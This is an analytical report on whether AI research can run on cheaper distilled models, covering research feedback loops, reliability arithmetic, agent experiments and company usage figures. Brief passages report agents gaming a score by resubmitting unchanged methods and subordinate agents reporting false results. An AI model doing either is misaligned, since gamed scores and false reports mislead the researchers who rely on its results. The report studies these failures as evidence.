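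Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. One study tried to use changes in the relative prices of researchers and experiments to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. Even the share of computing power that experiments use is uncertain. Dean estimates that experiments used 4% of OpenAI's total in 2024 and training runs used 40%, while Epoch AI estimates that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, because Epoch AI counts any training run that did not directly produce a released model as an experiment. By that definition, experiments take up most of the budget and the exponent for researchers is small.

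Eth and Davidson argue that a large workforce of automated researchers would find ways to use fewer chips. They could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson still lowered their estimate of r, their measure of the returns to software research, from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. Progress accelerates only when r is above 1, so the lower range includes both accelerating and non-accelerating progress.

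Guesses by people who follow AI companies closely fall in the middle of the table. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast (an exponent of 0.43), and reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eight times (0.33). Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. The author takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40 times (0.19) and considers it much too pessimistic. All three estimates are for faster researchers. Increasing the number of researchers by the same factor would probably speed up progress less, because people or copies working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

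### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If automated researchers improve the models that they run on, the improved models do better research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

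They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5, so doubling a model's effective training compute adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score. The condition then requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical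 workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, since the latest models have raised research productivity much more per point than early ones did. They call the calculation very rough, and the result depends heavily on engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

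Their condition covers only improvements in ability, so it leaves out what distillation would add by making researchers cheaper. A second version of their calculation can be used to estimate this, with the gain per ECI point equal to the exchange rate between ability and copies multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even at the more favourable exchange rate, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running them to reach the threshold, and at the less favourable one the whole budget would not be quite enough.

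If every gain in training efficiency also cut the compute needed to run each researcher by the same factor, the required share would fall to between a third and a half. This is the most favourable case for distillation, because a company that uses an efficiency gain to build a more able model may not also get researchers that need less compute. The 15% share in Dean's forecast is still far below that range, yet his scenario assumes that AI speeds up research about 2,000-fold by the end of 2027. The share and the speedup can both be right only if improvements in ability are worth far more than the 2023 estimates imply.

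The feedback could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most with improvements that take few resources to verify, such as making models cheaper to run. Some of these improvements have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. Similarly, if a project's automated researchers and their experiments use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems reduce only the compute the researchers need, the project's total compute can fall by at most half.

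## Whether AI research can run on distilled models or needs the frontier model

AI research ranges from debugging a training run to deciding what to study next, and cheap models suit some of these jobs much better than others. In 2026, agents running on strong models did well at research that a program could score and badly at open-ended projects. Cheaper models could probably take over much of the scored work. A company would gain little by running more copies of a weaker model on open-ended projects, since frontier models fail at those too. The experiments show which tasks might suit a distilled model, but most used one strong model throughout, and only one tested a cheaper model as the researcher.

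### How small differences in reliability add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake. It completes the task with probability

success = pⁿ

A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, and a model that gets 95% right completes it 36% of the time. At 100 steps, the completion rates are 37% and 0.6%. A four-point difference per step, which a test of short questions might barely detect, becomes a 60-fold difference in completion rate.

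A cheaper model can make up for this with extra attempts if the task is short enough. Suppose the 95% model is a student that costs a fifth as much per step as its 99% teacher. It produces more successes for the same compute until the task reaches

n = ln(5) / ln(0.99/0.95) = 39 steps

Beyond 39 steps, the teacher is the cheaper of the two.

This assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end. If a program can check the work along the way, the agent only has to repeat the part that failed. The table gives the expected compute needed to finish a 100-step task if the teacher uses 5 units of compute per step, the student uses 1 and the checks use none.

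| When a program checks the work | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1,370 | 16,900 |
| Every 20 steps | 611 | 279 |
| Every 10 steps | 553 | 167 |

The student costs 12 times as much as the teacher when its work is checked only at the end, but less than a third as much when it is checked every ten steps. Long tasks therefore need the frontier model mainly when nobody can check the intermediate results. Researchers notice immediately when a training script crashes, but a badly chosen dataset may go unnoticed until a reviewer reads the finished paper.

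Real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. But their failures also repeat, as GPT-5's did on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that in ordinary use, too, Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. That fits the formula, although long tasks are often harder in other ways.

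### What a lag costs in research

A student usually performs like a frontier model from a few months to a year earlier. Anthropic's published measurements of its successive models roughly indicate how much research ability changes over such periods.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code that trains a small AI model | 3 times (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
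| Success rate in the most open-ended coding sessions | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Cases where the model proposed a better next step than the researcher had taken | 51% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 64% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

In the speed-up test, the model rewrites the code to run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The frontier model made it 52 times as fast, while a student that performed like the best model of a year earlier would have made it three times as fast. The gap is this large even though a program scores the result, which seems to make the task ideal for a cheap model.

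To compare next steps, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% figure does not show that the model has better judgement than its researchers. With 129 cases, each percentage is also uncertain by about eight points either way. The success rates in the table come from a Claude judge too, and the mix of tasks that staff give Claude changes from month to month.

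Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research, have changed even faster. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%. The standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sol were nearly level. Fable 5.1 also used more tokens, and the benchmark covers science in general, not just AI research.

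None of these figures compares a teacher with its own student. They suggest that a lag of a few months matters more in research than a gap of a few benchmark points would imply. But if OpenAI's claims for GPT-6.1 Sol are right, the lag may be short for some skills, such as coding.

### Projects without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested strong models on research that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed since training. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and internet access. The papers' original authors then graded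 the agents' work on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents managed the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing processors and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven AI researchers and policy specialists who answered a question on this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

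Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never started over with a different approach.

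Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Cheaper tokens would not have helped them, because they had no good ideas for using them.

More copies of a student could each pursue a different idea, but somebody would have to recognise the best one. Suppose 10% of a teacher's project proposals are worth pursuing and 2% of a student's, and a reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of every 100 proposals from the student, the reviewer approves about 21, and fewer than two of those are good. The company then has to carry out about 13 projects to find one that works, compared with just over three if the teacher writes the proposals. Proposals cost little, but each project takes days of experiments, and using a cheaper model to write the proposals does not make those experiments cheaper. A better reviewer would help a great deal. The AI reviewer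 in this experiment may not be better, since it saw only bad papers and was never tested on whether it would approve good ones.

Kirgis and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 on the same questions without a reasoning trace. These agents skimmed the literature, wrote much less clearly and finished within a few days, and the researchers did not think the results were worth sending to the experts. The comparison varies inference compute within one model, so it provides little direct evidence about distillation. But it suggests that making an agent cheaper can make its open-ended work much worse, even where the expensive version is not good enough.

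As a check, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, with the same $3,000 budget. The model spent the money in just over two days, with little left for large experiments, and its paper had most of the same faults. The evidence is still thin because the study covered only two research questions, the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers released most of the logs and reviews so others can check their interpretation.

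### Research with a score

The same model did far better when its goal was to improve a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deceiving users, flattering them or obeying disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks already measure each of these behaviours.

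Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it. The rules excluded training data from a stronger model, so the agents could not distil good behaviour into the small one. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

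In the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Model usage cost about $4 an hour per agent, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If all five agents ran throughout, passing the best human idea cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's time. The $130 excludes the cost of the processors for training, which a cheaper model would not reduce.

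People had only one try, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per problem and learned from each result. The agents' best score is also partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would average about 2.6 standard deviations too high, or about 3.2 with five times as many cheap attempts. A company that runs many copies therefore needs a second test that isn't used in the search, as this experiment had.

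The researchers also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own. So when a reliable score exists, trying many options seems to matter more than a good initial choice, which favours cheap copies. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. On the problem of flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one approach, and agents that explored more widely did not score better. Five times as many copies would probably duplicate much of each other's work.

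In an earlier Anthropic project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a question that bears more directly on distilled researchers. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the question and designed the scoring.

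### A weaker researcher for a stronger model

Research on the newest model may require an AI researcher as capable as that model. The newest model makes mistakes that older ones never made, and an older model may not recognise or correct them. If so, a company could not leave the development of its next model to models distilled from the previous one.

Chen and his co-authors tested a mild version of this problem in the only experiment here that used a cheaper model as the researcher. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the ECI, to correct all ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. Sonnet could only write training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and raised the early model's score on an automated behaviour test to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's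 full training for good behaviour, scored 72%.

That is a good result for a cheaper model, but with several reservations. Sonnet searched for data that raised the score on the same test used for the final result, so luck and tuning may account for some of the 65%. The early version had already received some training of this kind. The gap of two ECI points is less than two months of frontier progress, whereas a small student can be a year behind. No run used Opus 4.8 for the job, so the experiment cannot show what the company lost by using the weaker model.

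Some tasks on a new model require more ability than others. Sonnet only needed to write examples of good behaviour and read a score. A researcher who must explain why a new model fails at a problem, with no way to test the explanation, probably needs to understand the problem about as well as the model does.

### Strong planners and cheap workers

A company could use a frontier model to plan a project and distilled models to carry it out.

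Suppose a project takes 100 steps, ten of which are planning decisions, and each step uses 5 units of compute on the teacher or 1 on the student. The teacher alone would use 500 units. If the teacher makes only the ten planning decisions and the student does the rest, the project uses 50 + 90 = 140 units. The teacher's steps use 50 units however little compute the student needs, so this split can save at most nine-tenths of the compute.

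As planner, the teacher also has to read the students' work. If reading a token uses a fifth as many units as writing one, as before, reading all 90 steps would add 90 units, for a total of 230, nearly half of what the teacher would use alone. Reading a summary a tenth as long would cut the total to about 150, but the teacher would then depend on the students' accounts of their own work.

Those accounts can be wrong. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent could delegate work to subordinate agents, which reported false results five times. The main agent caught every case because the researchers had told it to check. Both runs used Opus 4.8. Weaker subordinate agents might make more such errors, and the main agent would have to read more to catch them.

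It may also be hard to separate planning from the rest of the work. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. The agents went wrong later, when they had to decide from the results whether an experiment was too small or the idea didn't work. A planner that only writes instructions at the start and reads a report at the end would not be involved in these decisions. A mixed team needs the strong model to look at the data at many points, which makes it more expensive than the example suggests.

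OpenAI said in July that its stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of the weaker Luna and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the models' technical documentation does not mention this.

### What the developers' own staff use

Developers appear to give their own researchers the best model they have. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its most capable models do a great deal of its internal research and engineering. This is limited evidence that AI research needs the frontier model. Anthropic's figures suggest that the number of agents is limited by a shortage of suitable tasks or of people to check the results. If so, the company has no reason to save chips by using a worse model, though it might use one if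 chips became the limit.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of model usage a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. At the $150 an hour that the alignment study paid its researchers, a person costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the heaviest users' agents cost almost six times as much. A model at a fifth of the price would save a great deal if it did the work equally well.

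OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation now runs agents for 3.1 working days for every day a person works. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. When OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This could mean that planning takes few tokens, which would suit a mixed team of frontier and distilled models, or only that people still do the planning themselves.

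In August, OpenAI had to restrict work on GPT-6 Astra after finding that it might have dangerous hacking skills. Over the following week, computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and researchers moved enough work to other models to make up for about 85% of the drop. The figures don't show whether researchers learned as much from the replacement work, and they cover the models being studied, not the models acting as researchers.

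Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude does on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3 ("collaborates"), Claude does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where an AI system would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution by itself. Mint explains that Anthropic compiled the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages.

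If better models caused most of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, a student six months behind the frontier would still lead almost nothing. Better tools and more practice in delegating may also have contributed, and a student would benefit from those.

These company figures measure how much work agents do, and research may have sped up much less. Anthropic's risk report put the overall speed-up of its research at less than twofold, well below the fourfold gain its staff had reported in a survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that answers to such surveys are hard to calibrate.

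### Matching models to tasks

Length, ease of checking and novelty together give a rough guide to where a cheaper model is good enough.

| Kind of task | Example | Would a cheaper model do? |
|---|---|---|
| Short, easy to check, familiar | Repairing a crashed training run | Probably |
| Long, with checks along the way, familiar | Speeding up code, reproducing a published result | Probably, if it lags by a few months and not by a year |
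| Easy to score, new | Finding a training method that raises a benchmark score | Plausibly; one slightly weaker model did well |
| Long, hard to check, familiar | Reviewing the literature, writing a paper | Doubtful; a strong model did much worse without its reasoning trace |
| Hard to check, new | Choosing a question, abandoning a failing approach | No, and frontier models also fail |

OpenAI's experience supports the top row. Several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them. Fixing experiments is also the kind of work a small specialist model could learn.

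RE-Bench, an older METR benchmark of self-contained machine learning problems, gives a similar picture for longer tasks. In 2025, Transformer reported that AI systems were ahead of human experts on it for the first two hours and behind after that. Frontier models can now complete much longer tasks, so a student model a few months behind them should also get past two hours. METR researcher Charles Foster cautioned at the time that the benchmark was far easier than real AI research.

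How much of AI research belongs in each row is disputed. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, the top three rows cover most of the work, and students could do a good part of it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Even if it is a small part, it could hold back the rest, because choosing the wrong direction wastes all the work the students then do.

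### A comparison that would settle it

The most useful experiment would give the same research projects to three teams with the same total compute: a frontier model working alone, a larger number of students distilled from that model, and a mixture in which the frontier model plans and checks the work. The compute budget would have to cover the experiments as well as the agents, so that no team could gain an advantage by running its experiments on more processors. Some projects would have an automatic score, and experts would grade the rest without knowing which team had produced each result.

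Distinguishing a team that succeeds at 60% of its projects from one that succeeds at 40%, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 95 projects per team. For three teams, that is 285 projects. At $3,000 each, they would cost about $860,000 in model usage, not counting the processors and the experts' time. A frontier company could afford that, but it would be a lot for a university group.

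Outsiders could not easily run this comparison, because they rarely have both a frontier model and a student that they know its developer distilled from it. Anthropic has also deliberately limited what Fable 5 will do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to its systems comparable to that of its own staff, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They would be well placed to grade the comparison if Anthropic agreed to run it.
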